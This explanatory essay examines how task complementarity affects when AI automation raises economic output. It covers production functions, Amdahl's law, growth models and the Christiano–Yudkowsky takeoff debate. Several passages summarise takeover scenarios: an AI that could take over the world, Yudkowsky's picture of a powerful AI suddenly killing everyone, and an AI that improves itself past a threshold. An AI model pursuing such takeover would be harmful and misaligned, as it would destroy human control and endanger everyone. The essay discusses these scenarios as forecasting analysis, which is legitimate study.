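# Task complementarity and the timing of economic gains from AI automation

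## Tasks, complements and takeoff: the ideas the argument uses

Task complementarity means that doing more of one step in a production process, or doing it better, is worth little unless the other steps keep up. It matters for economic forecasts because AI takes over work piecemeal. If the steps were independent, each automated step would add its own share to output, and economies would grow visibly faster as AI spread. If the steps depend on one another, much of the gain may arrive only when machines can do the last few, and growth could look ordinary until shortly before that.

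A hypothetical firm installs solar panels on houses. It has ten workers, one for each step: finding customers, measuring the roof from satellite pictures, designing the layout, pricing it, drawing up the contract, applying for the permit, ordering parts, scheduling, mounting the panels and sending the bill. Together they finish one house a day. Then software takes over every step except mounting, at almost no cost. What has the firm gained?

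If the nine office workers leave, the firm still finishes one house a day, because the person on the roof works no faster. The firm saves nine wages, and the wider economy gains whatever the nine produce elsewhere. If all nine learn to mount panels instead, and there are enough customers, the firm finishes ten houses a day. The software is the same in both cases, and the automation share, the fraction of tasks that machines do without people, is 90 percent in both, but the firm's output is ten times higher in the second.

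### Work as a set of tasks

Economists who study automation break production into tasks, single steps that either a person or a machine carries out. They do this because an older approach, which calculates output from total capital and total labour, hides how a technology affects different jobs, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) argues. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, starts from a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998. In that model, one unit of labour produces one unit of any task that hasn't been automated, and after automation one unit of capital (machines, computers, software) produces it instead.

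Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, let people and machines differ in how good they are at each task. In slightly simplified notation, the amount of task i that gets done is

Yᵢ = aᵢKᵢ + bᵢLᵢ

where Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour that the firm puts on the task, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the amounts that one unit of each can do. The firm uses machines when aᵢ/r is at least as large as bᵢ/w, with r the rental price of capital and w the wage. In other words, it looks at how much of the task a dollar buys. A machine half as productive as a person takes over the task if it costs less than half as much. Automating a task means making that switch, so a task that an AI system can do in a demonstration, but that firms still find cheaper to give to people, does not count as automated.

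Within a task, people and machines are substitutes, because the plus sign in the formula means that either can do the work without the other. They may still be complements when they do different tasks. For example, software can replace the clerk who applies for permits and still complement the worker on the roof, who can do nothing without a permit.

Measures of a job's "exposure" to AI typically count the share of its tasks that AI can do, as if the tasks were not complements but contributed separately to the result. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, thinks this is almost certainly wrong for most real jobs. A cook who follows only most of the recipe is not good enough, nor is a programmer whose code only partly works. These examples are persuasive about single jobs and products, but less persuasive about a whole economy, where buyers who find one product scarce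 can often switch to another. Charles Jones's *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* allows for both, with inputs that are complements in production and final goods that are easily substituted in consumption.

### Three production functions

A production function turns amounts of tasks into an amount of output. The strictest kind assumes fixed proportions (economists also call it Leontief, after Wassily Leontief):

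Y = min(x₁, x₂, …, x₁₀)

Each x is the amount of one task, measured so that a finished product needs one unit of each. Output equals the amount of the scarcest task. If the solar firm's software can handle permits and contracts for a thousand houses a day but its roofer can handle only one house, the firm finishes one house, and the other 999 permits and contracts add nothing to that day's output.

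Fixed proportions concern quantity. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, was interested in quality. His theory takes its name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the launch temperature made one kind of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In his function the qualities of the tasks multiply:

E(y) = k^α · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · nB

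E(y) is expected output, k is capital, α measures how much capital adds to output, n is the number of tasks, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone performs perfectly. The most important variable is q, the expected fraction of the product's full value that remains after a worker performs a task. A q of 0.95 may describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who always reduces the value by 5 percent. Extra workers cannot make up for low quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

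Suppose ten people each do one task at quality 0.9, and ignore everything except quality. The product then has 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35, of its full value. If machines take over nine tasks and perform them perfectly, this rises to 0.9, more than two and a half times as much. The gains grow with each task perfected. The first adds about 0.04, the ninth adds 0.09 and the tenth would add 0.10. Partial automation therefore raises the product's value in this model, provided that someone competent still does the remaining task. If the firm dismisses that person and the tenth task fails, q₁₀ is zero and the product is worth nothing, however good the nine machines are. Mediocre machines can also lower the value. With nine of them at quality 0.8 and a person at 0.9, it would fall from 0.35 to 0.12.

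Kremer was writing about rich and poor countries, not machines. By the figures he used, income per head in the United States was twenty times that of Bangladesh even after adjusting for prices, and it was hard to see how differences in equipment or skill could explain so large a gap. In his model, small differences in skill have large effects because the quality of each task multiplies the value of the rest. Ten workers at quality 0.95 keep 0.60 of the value, while ten at 0.9 keep 0.35, so people who are less than 6 percent better produce over 70 percent more. Better workers also attract more capital, since they waste less of what the firm pays to rent it, and this widens the gap further. Wages in the model rise with quality q to the power n/(1 − α), which is the fifteenth power for ten tasks and an α of one third.

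The same function explains why people of similar skill work together. A firm with nine careful workers has the most to lose from a careless tenth, so it bids the most for another careful one. Kremer's example was that secretaries in investment banks earn more than secretaries in retail banks. He also used the model to explain why small firms dominate in poor countries, because products with many steps are profitable only when workers rarely make mistakes. He granted that each of these facts could have other causes, and based his case on the function fitting so many of them.

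Fixed proportions are too strict for many purposes. A restaurant short of waiters can let its guests fetch their own plates. Growth models therefore often use a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which a single number, σ, sets how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With ten equally important tasks it reads

Y = [(x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + x₁₀^ρ) / 10]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

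More exactly, σ is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two tasks when their relative price changes by 1 percent. As σ falls to 0, the formula approaches one in which tasks are used in fixed proportions. When σ is 1, it is a product of the tasks, each raised to a power. As σ grows without limit, it approaches a plain average, in which any task can replace any other. The O-ring function is also a product, but no q can exceed 1, so perfect work on nine tasks cannot make up for poor work on the tenth.

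When σ is below 1, every task is essential, as Jones and Tonetti put it, and even an infinite amount of some tasks gives only finite output while others remain limited. Suppose all ten tasks start at 1, so that output is 1, and machines then do nine of them in unlimited amounts while the tenth stays at 1. Output can rise to at most 10 if σ is 0.5 and about 2.2 if σ is 0.25, and with fixed proportions it stays at 1. If σ is 1 or above, output has no limit. Two people who agree about what AI will be able to do can therefore still disagree enormously about its effect on output, because they assume different values of σ.

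### The Baumol effect and Amdahl's law

A bottleneck, or weak link, is a task whose scarcity limits total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses transistors as an example. Desktop computer users now have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

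Weak links also take a growing share of spending. The Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967, is this shift of spending towards whatever improves slowly. When farming or manufacturing becomes more productive, its prices fall. People buy more of its products, but not enough to offset the lower price, so its share of total spending shrinks and the share of slow-improving services grows. In the CES example with σ at 0.5, a tenfold increase in nine of the ten tasks multiplies output by about 5.3 and raises the tenth task's cost share, its share of total spending, from 10 to 53 percent. Another tenfold increase in those nine adds only 74 percent to output. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

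Computer engineers know a similar limit as Amdahl's law, after the argument that Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, made about faster machines. The part of a program that nobody speeds up limits the speed-up of the whole. If a fraction p of the running time becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

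times faster. Make three quarters of a program instantaneous and it runs four times as fast, never more. Make nine of ten equal parts instantaneous and the limit is ten, the same number as for the solar firm whose office staff all learned to mount panels. The agreement is no accident. A processor that finishes one part of a program moves straight on to the next, so all the time it saves goes to the slow part. An economy offers no such guarantee. Office workers may not be able to do the work on the roof, or may not want to, and the movement of freed workers to the remaining human tasks (reallocation) is something to establish rather than assume.

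### Takeoff and the output-doubling criterion

Takeoff is the transition from AI with limited economic effect to AI that transforms the world. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) describes it as AI going from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. These durations are of little use without a defined start and end, which writers usually don't give.

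In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed, the output-doubling criterion, that anyone could at least in principle check against statistics. Takeoff is slow if "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" comes before "the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". Similarly, a doubling within eight years should come before a doubling within two.

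Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be unprecedented in modern economic history. World output now takes around 25 years to double, which means growth of a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. Christiano's takeoff is slow only in that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

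AI Impacts checked whether the world economy had ever broken the rule by doubling without first having doubled in at most four times as many years. It found two apparent cases, both in periods for which estimates are sparse. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years, and probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the arrival of farming. The Industrial Revolution was gradual by the same check. Past growth has mostly followed the pattern Christiano expects from AI, though his reasons for expecting it go beyond the historical record.

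Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued the opposite view and expects AI to fail the test. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a discussion of Christiano's proposal, he describes growth staying at about 5 percent a year until a powerful AI suddenly kills everyone. He says that if turning the solar system into something else within days counts as a doubling of output, he is happy to argue that no four-year doubling will come first.

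Takeoff speed matters to people who plan for advanced AI because it determines whether there will be a clear economic warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a slow takeoff, people can see that something enormous is happening before the situation becomes desperate. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to act. Many companies and states shape the outcome, so it makes sense to invest in influencing policy. A fast takeoff leaves little time for any of this. Safety methods have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error on systems of comparable power, and whoever builds the first such system may control what follows.

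The slides of *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows. Christiano's criterion measures impact, which complementarity could hold down while capabilities improve steadily. Suppose a whole economy worked like the solar firm, office workers could not move to the roof, and machines took over one more task each year. Output would barely move for nine years, then jump in the tenth. Someone who counted automated tasks would have nine years of warning that someone who watched only the growth figures would miss.

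## The case for visible growth before takeoff

If Christiano (2018) is right, the growth figures would also give plenty of warning. His essay *Takeoff speeds* is mostly about the years before anyone builds a superintelligent AI. People who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one largely agree about what such a system could do, but disagree about how much impact weaker systems would already have had on the world by the time it was built. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, in which AI has large economic effects earlier than in a fast one.

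Participants in the online discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI* quote the passage where he puts numbers on this. He expects AI that can make world output grow by, say, 50 percent a year to arrive before AI that can make it grow by 100 percent, with years between the two rather than months or decades. He watches output because he considers it a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones.

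### A slightly worse AI comes first

The argument, which Yudkowsky goes through line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano, has two premises. The first is that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast as the better one would. Few people would deny the first premise, but the argument depends mostly on the second, and complementarity is a direct reason to doubt it. A machine that does nine of a firm's ten tasks is only slightly worse than one that does all ten, but it may be worth far less.

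The human brain looks like a counterexample. Chimpanzees have similar brains but almost no technology, so a small improvement seems to have made an enormous difference. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, and a trait can change abruptly when nothing selects for it. AI developers do select for usefulness, so if general reasoning makes a system more useful, they will build it in as early as they can, even if the system becomes slower or more expensive. The first general systems should therefore be weak. This is a decent explanation of why the human case might mislead, but it isn't evidence against Yudkowsky's view that usefulness doesn't rise smoothly.

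Christiano makes a similar argument about adoption. Firms take a long time to deploy current AI and would deploy very powerful AI quickly, so he expects there to be systems in between that take an intermediate time to deploy.

Christiano pictures the resulting path as a sum, x + y, where x is what people produce and y, which grows faster, is what AI produces (Yudkowsky and Christiano). Suppose people's output stays at 100 while AI's starts at 8 and doubles every year. Over the next five years, total output grows by 7, 14, 24, 39 and 56 percent. AI overtakes people in the fourth year without a sudden jump in total output, which more than doubles over the first four years. After that, the time left until takeoff depends on how long AI's impact takes to double, which Christiano guessed was about a year rather than weeks.

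The plus sign means that people and machines are substitutes, as in Jones and Tonetti's formula for a single task. If they do complementary tasks, y adds little to output unless x keeps up, and output may not follow this path.

### The profit argument

Christiano also argues from what investors would do. Suppose a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Then it was almost certainly worth somebody's while, six months earlier, to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform it, because the owner would enjoy six months of absurd profits. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

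1. Shortly before takeoff, investors can see that advanced AI is valuable, and they will pay for it.
2. With half the money and six months' less progress, a developer can build a system that is worse but still very capable.
3. That system earns more than it costs, even if a better one replaces it after six months.
4. Investors don't leave such profits lying around, so somebody builds it.
5. The same holds for the system before that one, and for the one before that.

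If all five steps hold, every system has a slightly weaker predecessor that was already making money. The argument doesn't require implausibly large profits. World output is above $100 trillion a year, so a system that raised it by 1 percent for six months would add at least $500 billion. An owner who kept a tenth of that could pay for a $50 billion training run.

The argument also applies to military power. If an AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a fairly large advantage, and used it to take what the owner has.

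Competition should also make sudden leaps rarer. Christiano thinks it is easier to improve something on which people have spent little. In 2021 he estimated spending at around $10 billion a year on AI research and around $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected something more like trillions before takeoff. A single laboratory could surprise everyone at the board game Go, where it had few well-funded rivals, but it would find that harder in an industry that had already spent trillions looking for improvements.

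But investors can spend trillions on something before it raises output. Christiano expected much of the money to come from hopes of future profit, although he thought revenues would probably reach the trillions too. He guessed that steel production would stay about level, with new industrial capacity going into computers. If most of the value arrives with the last system in the series, investors might pay for all the earlier ones as steps towards it, without needing any of them to earn back its cost. Step 3 would then be false, even though everyone had behaved rationally. The profit argument gives good grounds to think that somebody will collect the value of partial automation if there is any, but it can't establish that partial automation is valuable.

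### People fill the gaps

AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a reason to think so in Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), another discussion about the path to advanced AI. He argues against expecting many thresholds in AI's impact, because people will be there at every stage to do the work that AI can't yet do.

In the solar firm, software that can only draw up contracts would never put a panel on a roof by itself, but it is useful from its first day because nine people do everything else. A year later it may also handle permits, and then pricing. The people's share of the work shrinks gradually, with no single day on which it passes to machines.

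Ngo uses the same idea to explain why human history did have a threshold. Culture changed our species abruptly because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from. He thinks humans would have developed more gradually if there had been one. AI, by contrast, is developing alongside humans and can rely on us for whatever it lacks.

None of this guarantees growth, because gap-filling ensures only that the firm still finishes houses, not that it finishes more. Output rises only if the people who used to handle contracts and permits find other work that somebody needs. Yudkowsky accepts something like Ngo's premise but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that AI will have little effect on output until it can bypass the human economy.

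### When the last person leaves

Even if automation is gradual, output could jump when machines take over the last human task. As long as people do one task in ten, their speed may limit everything else, and that limit disappears when machines take over that task. Christiano considers this objection in *Takeoff speeds*, under the heading "Discontinuities at 100% automation", and answers that by the time people leave a process completely, they will have been "modestly improving output rather than acting as a sharp bottleneck".

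Large gains can come before full automation if machines can do the last task badly before they do it well. Suppose the solar firm buys twenty robots that mount panels at a quarter of a person's speed. Together they finish five houses a day, and the roofer finishes one more. When the roofer retires, output falls from six houses a day to five. The end of human work is a minor event here because the large gains came earlier, when the robots were still much slower than a person.

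It makes less sense for tasks in which bad work is worthless. Twenty robots that install leaky roofs can't replace one good roofer, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one in Kremer's theory. The law may also require a qualified person to approve each installation, in which case even excellent software contributes nothing to that step until the law changes. In such cases the person can remain a severe bottleneck right up until the task is automated.

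### Growth models with partial automation

Growth theory gives the gradual view some support independent of Christiano's intuitions about technology. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review models in which machines take over tasks or become better substitutes for workers, and report that this typically speeds up growth and lowers labour's share of income. The models in which people keep some of the tasks are the most relevant to the timing of the gains.

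*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) distinguishes growth effects, which last, from level effects, which raise output once. A level effect can still produce very rapid growth for a while if it happens quickly enough. The paper calls growth explosive when world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent in a year.

Their model uses the CES function with a continuous range of tasks instead of ten. The economy has a fixed total of inputs, which it can spread over the tasks as it likes. Machines then take over all tasks except a fraction f, and do them in unlimited amounts. The inputs all move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/f times as much as before, and output rises by a factor of

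f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

With f at 0.1 and ρ at −1, which means a σ of 0.5, output rises a hundredfold.

This hundredfold rise is the product of two tenfold rises. One comes from having unlimited amounts of nine tenths of the tasks, and it matches the limit of 10 in the earlier ten-task example. The other comes from moving all the resources once used for those tasks to the last tenth. Output would rise only tenfold if no resources moved, or if they all moved but the tasks were needed in fixed proportions, as in the solar firm whose whole office staff learned to mount panels.

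Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for σ, 0.45 to 0.87, from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, which is not quite the same as how easily one task replaces another. They suggest that a ρ below about −2, or a σ below a third, would block massive increases in output. But with f at 0.1, their formula gives a 32-fold increase when σ is a third, and at least a tenfold one however low σ is. The size of f matters more. If people keep half of the tasks (f = 0.5), output rises only fourfold at a σ of 0.5.

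How fast output grows then depends on how long this takes. If output grows a hundredfold at a steady rate over 26 years, it doubles about every four years, as Christiano's criterion requires. Over a century, the same increase amounts to less than 5 percent a year. The model provides no basis for deciding which is more likely.

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge such weaknesses. Assuming unlimited supplies of the automated tasks inflates the result, because if AI only ever adds nine times the inputs that people supplied, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most. They also see no obvious reason why f should be below a quarter. They trust this argument less than their other two, which concern AI that speeds up research and a fast-growing stock of digital workers.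 But those two assume AI that can replace human labour broadly, so they are of little help with the years before such AI exists.

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* instead bases its timing on a modified version of a model that Tom Davidson developed in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In Davidson's model, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the effective compute of the largest training run, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. His best guess was that AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all tasks as to do 20 percent of them, and the model's median prediction was that developers would achieve this increase in three years.

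In the first modification, AI takes over tasks as in the original model until automation reaches a ceiling and stops forever.

| Highest share of tasks AI can do | Years of double-digit growth | Peak annual growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2037 onwards | 85% |
| 99% | 2037 to 2100 | 81% |
| 95% | 2037 to 2084 | 71% |
| 90% | 2038 to 2072 | 60% |
| 80% | 2038 to 2052 | 44% |
| 60% | 2038 to 2048 | 23% |
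| 40% | 2044 to 2049 | 12% |
| 20% | none | 6% |

Bottlenecks eventually limit growth in every row except the first, because the slowest-growing task sets the long-run pace, but this can take decades. With a ceiling of 90 percent, growth still passes the 50 percent a year that Christiano has in mind. His output-doubling criterion, which requires growth of about 19 percent a year, seems to need a ceiling of around 60 percent. With a ceiling of 40 percent, growth would be faster than the world economy has ever seen but too slow to meet that criterion.

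A permanent ceiling is somewhat artificial, so the second modification lets AI reach the hardest tasks late. If the last tenth of tasks takes a thousand or a million times more compute than the original model assumed, growth peaks at 59 percent a year. If it takes a billion times more, growth peaks at 60 percent. These peaks are almost identical to the one with a 90 percent ceiling, which suggests that automating the first nine tenths of tasks produces them. Across these three cases, the time between the start of double-digit growth and full automation lengthens from 6 years to 9 and then 15. The fastest growth in these runs can therefore come before full automation, which is the reverse of back-loaded value.

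*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a different reason to expect a long tail. In its model, data makes machines more productive, and automation can be fast at first but take very long to become nearly complete. If capital doesn't accumulate, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time. For example, a share equal to 1/t, with t in years, would reach 10 percent in year 10 but 1 percent only in year 100. Such a tail would leave a lot of time for growth to become visible, if the early automation raises output.

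### Selling, combining and deploying partial automation

AI can produce visible growth before takeoff only if people want systems that do just part of a job. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano predicted "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, and a large increase in coding speed well before takeoff. Coding assistants did improve in steps, and programmers paid for them at each stage. But code is a favourable case, because a programmer can test a suggestion and discard it if it doesn't work. A system that is right nine times in ten is much less attractive to a buyer who can't check its work, or whose product would be ruined by one mistake.

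Growth from partial automation also depends on workers moving to the tasks that remain, and the growth models mostly assume that they do. Erdil and Besiroglu let inputs move freely to those tasks. Davidson's model has no unemployment until AI does every task. This is plausible when software speeds up part of a programmer's day, but less so when it replaces all truck drivers at once. Some drivers wouldn't find other work quickly, so the burst of growth would be smaller or later than in the tables. The models show how much partial automation could add if reallocation works well, but they aren't evidence that it will.

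Finally, firms must be allowed to use the AI they buy. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* points out that growth depends on deployment, not capabilities. GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, but when the startup DoNotPay planned to feed live AI instructions into a courtroom, several state bar associations threatened it with criminal charges. Christiano accepts that such obstacles could prove his forecast wrong. When he talks about AI making research twice as fast, he means the whole process, including realistic bottlenecks, and he says he will have been wrong if a human gatekeeper always holds it up. He also thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people will not or cannot use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day become willing.

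## The case that most value arrives with the last tasks

Christiano treats human gatekeepers who hold up everything else as an exception that could prove his forecast wrong. People who expect the gains from AI to arrive late think such gatekeepers are normal, and that machines could therefore do most of the world's work without changing the economy much.

The argument predates current AI. One early source is a growth model by the economist Robin Hanson, although the model supports the argument less than some readers have thought.

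### Hanson's continuum of jobs

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) models how growth would change if computers became cheap enough to do human work. It cautiously assumes that general technology improves by 1 percent a year, the population grows by 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. As long as people do the work, world output grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines can replace them, output grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months. Growth speeds up partly because computers improve faster than other technology, and partly because the number of machine workers, unlike the human population, can grow as fast as firms want.

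In this simplest version, computers become able to do every human job at the same moment, so the sudden jump is an assumption. Hanson then makes automation gradual. He lines up all jobs from 0 to 1 in order of people's advantage over computers. At any time, computers do the jobs below some border b and people do those above it, and b moves up as computers get cheaper. Output Y is given by

ln Y = ln A + β ln K + ρ ∫₀¹ ln f(θ) dθ

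where A is the level of technology, K is capital other than computers, f(θ) is the amount of job θ that gets done, and β and ρ set how strongly output responds to capital and to work.

Hanson writes that each job "strongly complements all the others", because doing one better makes it more valuable to do the rest well. But the logarithms in his model make the elasticity of substitution, σ, exactly 1, so enough of some jobs can make up for a shortage of others. Human workers receive a share ρ(1 − b) of output, which shrinks as machines take over jobs, whereas the Baumol effect could make that share grow.

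Growth therefore appears early. In one of his examples, people's advantage is three times as large in the job at 0.75 as in the job at 0.25, and the share of jobs done by machines rises from a quarter to three quarters in four years. Output per person grows by an average of 22 percent a year over that period. This is enough to double world output in four years, as Christiano's criterion requires, while people still do a quarter of the jobs at the end.

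Hanson says that growth gets an extra push when b is close to 1. But the term he refers to simplifies to ρ times the speed at which b rises, so the push comes from automating jobs quickly, at whatever stage. In another variant, where technology improves with production experience, the gains come very early. The doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months before machines take over 4 percent of human labour's original share.

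Some readers interpreted the model differently. In their account, the remaining human tasks make up a growing share of GDP, and the whole process speeds up from a human pace to a computer's when machines take over the last of those tasks. This account combines the Baumol effect with Amdahl's law and requires σ to be below 1. The table compares it with Hanson's formula, using his numbers and assuming that automation stops at each level.

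| Share automated | Yearly growth in Hanson's formula | Speed-up by Amdahl's law, with machines 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 2 times |
| 90% | 37% | 10 times |
| 99% | 44% | 91 times |
| 100% | 45% | 1,000 times |

The two columns show a comparable pattern, although their numbers can't be compared directly because one gives a growth rate and the other a one-off multiple. Automating the last percent of jobs adds one percentage point to growth in Hanson's model, while under Amdahl's law automating the last percent of the work makes the process eleven times faster.

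Even the Amdahl column doesn't imply that growth would look ordinary until the last tasks are automated. A process that is 90 percent automated already runs ten times as fast. If a whole economy made that much progress over ten years, its output would grow by about 26 percent a year, far above ordinary growth. The tenfold gain is small only compared with the thousandfold gain that follows. For growth to stay ordinary, something must also keep the early gains from showing up in output.

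### Automating 99 percent of science

The same worry arises within a single activity, such as scientific research. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that AI could speed up science and technology enough to make the future radically unfamiliar. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he still thinks this follows if AI can automate everything that scientific progress requires. The weak point he identifies is that AI might automate only 99 percent of it.

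AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait for a regulator. They might be able to do a task but not get the chance because people don't instinctively trust them. Karnofsky finds it plausible that the missing 1 percent would then dramatically reduce growth. He adds that even AI that could do everything human scientists do might have to wait for real-world experiments to finish.

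His concession also affects how to read expert forecasts. The surveys he had relied on asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who pictured slightly less capable machines may have given a date for AI that would have a much smaller impact than the question implied.

Karnofsky argues in defence that the automation has to be extreme only in a fairly small set of activities. AI that kept improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough, since each helps to make more of the others. He admits he hasn't shown how every step could run without people.

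If this defence works, a late and sudden gain is more likely. A few industries could finish automating while the rest of the economy, and therefore the growth figures, still looked normal. Fully automating those industries would matter far more than partly automating everything else.

### Throughput, presence and speed

People who call a human task a bottleneck may mean that it limits how much gets done (throughput), that somebody has to be there however little they do (presence), or that the process can't go faster than a person (speed). These limits often occur together, but they affect the timing of the gains differently.

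Throughput is the limit in the solar firm because one roofer can finish only one house a day. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay from February 2026, describes a similar limit in software. Programmers are excited about how fast they can now produce code, but also confused about how to keep up with that pace. If AI tools write a hundred changes a day and people can check only ten, only ten are added to the program each day.

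More people or another machine can relieve this kind of bottleneck. The essay gives the example of the British textile industry, where faster weaving made yarn scarce and faster spinning then made fibre scarce. Each advance moved the bottleneck, but Britain produced more cloth without waiting for the last improvement. Jones and Tonetti are also describing limits on throughput when they argue that slowly improving labour can hold back output after machines have taken over most tasks.

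When a job requires a person to be present throughout, automating most of it may not save any labor. Imagine a taxi that drives itself 99 percent of the time but needs a safety driver for the rest, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. An hour of an ordinary taxi costs $30, with $20 for the driver and $10 for the car. Self-driving equipment adds $5, so an hour costs $35 with the safety driver on board and $15 without one. The company loses money on the technology until it can handle the last 1 percent of the driving, and then saves $15 an hour.

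A more skilled or faster driver makes no difference here, and neither does reducing the driver's work from 1 percent to a tenth of a percent. The company does gain if one person can watch twenty cars from an office, since an hour then costs $16. But then each car no longer needs a person in it, and the number of cars one person can watch becomes an ordinary throughput limit.

Speed matters most when each step depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a laboratory needs a day to design an experiment and another day to run it, and has to see the result before it can design the next. It completes one round every two days. AI that designs experiments in a minute doubles the pace to about one round a day. If a robot can then run the experiment in ten minutes, the laboratory completes about 130 rounds a day, which is 130 times as many as with the AI alone.

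Hiring more people wouldn't have achieved this. A hundred technicians could run a hundred independent experiments at once, but they would still have to wait for the result of one experiment before running another that depends on it.

Christiano's answer to this argument is that people will be only modestly useful by the time they leave a process. Yudkowsky replies that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how machines surpassed people at Go (Yudkowsky and Christiano). The board games are weaker evidence than he suggests, because people did pass through a short stage of modest usefulness. *Gwern about centaurs* estimates that teams of a person and a machine were worthwhile for barely a decade in chess and for a year at best in Go. The player and the program were also both choosing moves, which makes them substitutes within one task, so their history is little evidence about bottlenecks.

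Horses are a better example of a bottleneck that limited speed, because a carriage could go no faster than its horse, however good its wheels were. Yet the first cars were hardly faster than a trotting horse, and the large gains in speed came as engines improved. Christiano expects the same pattern with AI.

### The wages saved along the way

The main objection to the claim that most value arrives with the last tasks is that automating nine steps out of ten still saves a great deal of labour. Suppose everyone at the solar firm earns $300 a day. Labour for one house costs $3,000 before automation and $300 after software takes over the nine office tasks. Automating the roof work as well would save only another $300. If the nine office workers find other jobs where they produce as much as before, nine tenths of the saving comes before the last task is automated and shows up as extra output elsewhere.

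This objection is right about a single firm in a large economy, so complementarity alone is not enough to delay the gains. Most of the gains arrive with the last tasks only if the freed labour has no good use or the firm can't release it.

The first condition concerns the rest of the economy. The firm saves $2,700 a day whatever happens to the nine people it dismisses. If they stay unemployed, the country still gets one house a day, and the saving only moves income from them to the owner or customers. This weakens the link between profit and growth that Christiano relies on. Investors could earn a good return on partial automation and fund more of it while total output stayed the same.

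When one firm automates, unemployment doesn't usually follow, because its customers spend what they save on other things that people have to produce. Unemployment is harder to avoid if AI takes over the same office tasks everywhere at once, because all the office workers then need jobs in the few kinds of work that remain.

The taxi meets the second condition. Its safety driver has almost nothing to do but can't work for somebody else during the ride. Many ordinary jobs have the same problem to a lesser degree. Software that writes a receptionist's letters may save an hour a day, but if someone has to be at the desk until five, the employer still pays for the full day and gains only the other work the receptionist does in that hour. Firms may do better to wait until they can automate several tasks together, a decision economists modelled in 2026.

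Where speed is the bottleneck, the objection is correct but can leave out most of the gain. The laboratory that automates its designs saves the designers' wages immediately but still completes only one round a day. If the value of research depends mainly on how soon discoveries come, the jump to 130 rounds a day may be worth far more than all the wages combined, and it comes only when the last human step is automated.

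The case that most value arrives with the last tasks is strongest where a person must be present, or where the speed of a long sequence of tasks matters more than its cost. It is weakest where the bottleneck is only a shortage of workers, since workers freed from automated tasks may be able to do the remaining work.

### Yudkowsky's reasons for an abrupt end

Yudkowsky also expects growth to look ordinary until very late, but mostly for reasons other than complementarity. He dismisses Christiano's discussion of what happens at full automation as "not very relevant to my whole worldview". In his scenario, nobody receives the late gain because the AI that ends ordinary growth also kills everyone.

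Much of Yudkowsky's argument rests on capability thresholds. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was just short of doing so. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, but keeps growing if the average is 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI may behave the same way, with a mediocre self-improver arriving perhaps only a month or an hour before a great one.

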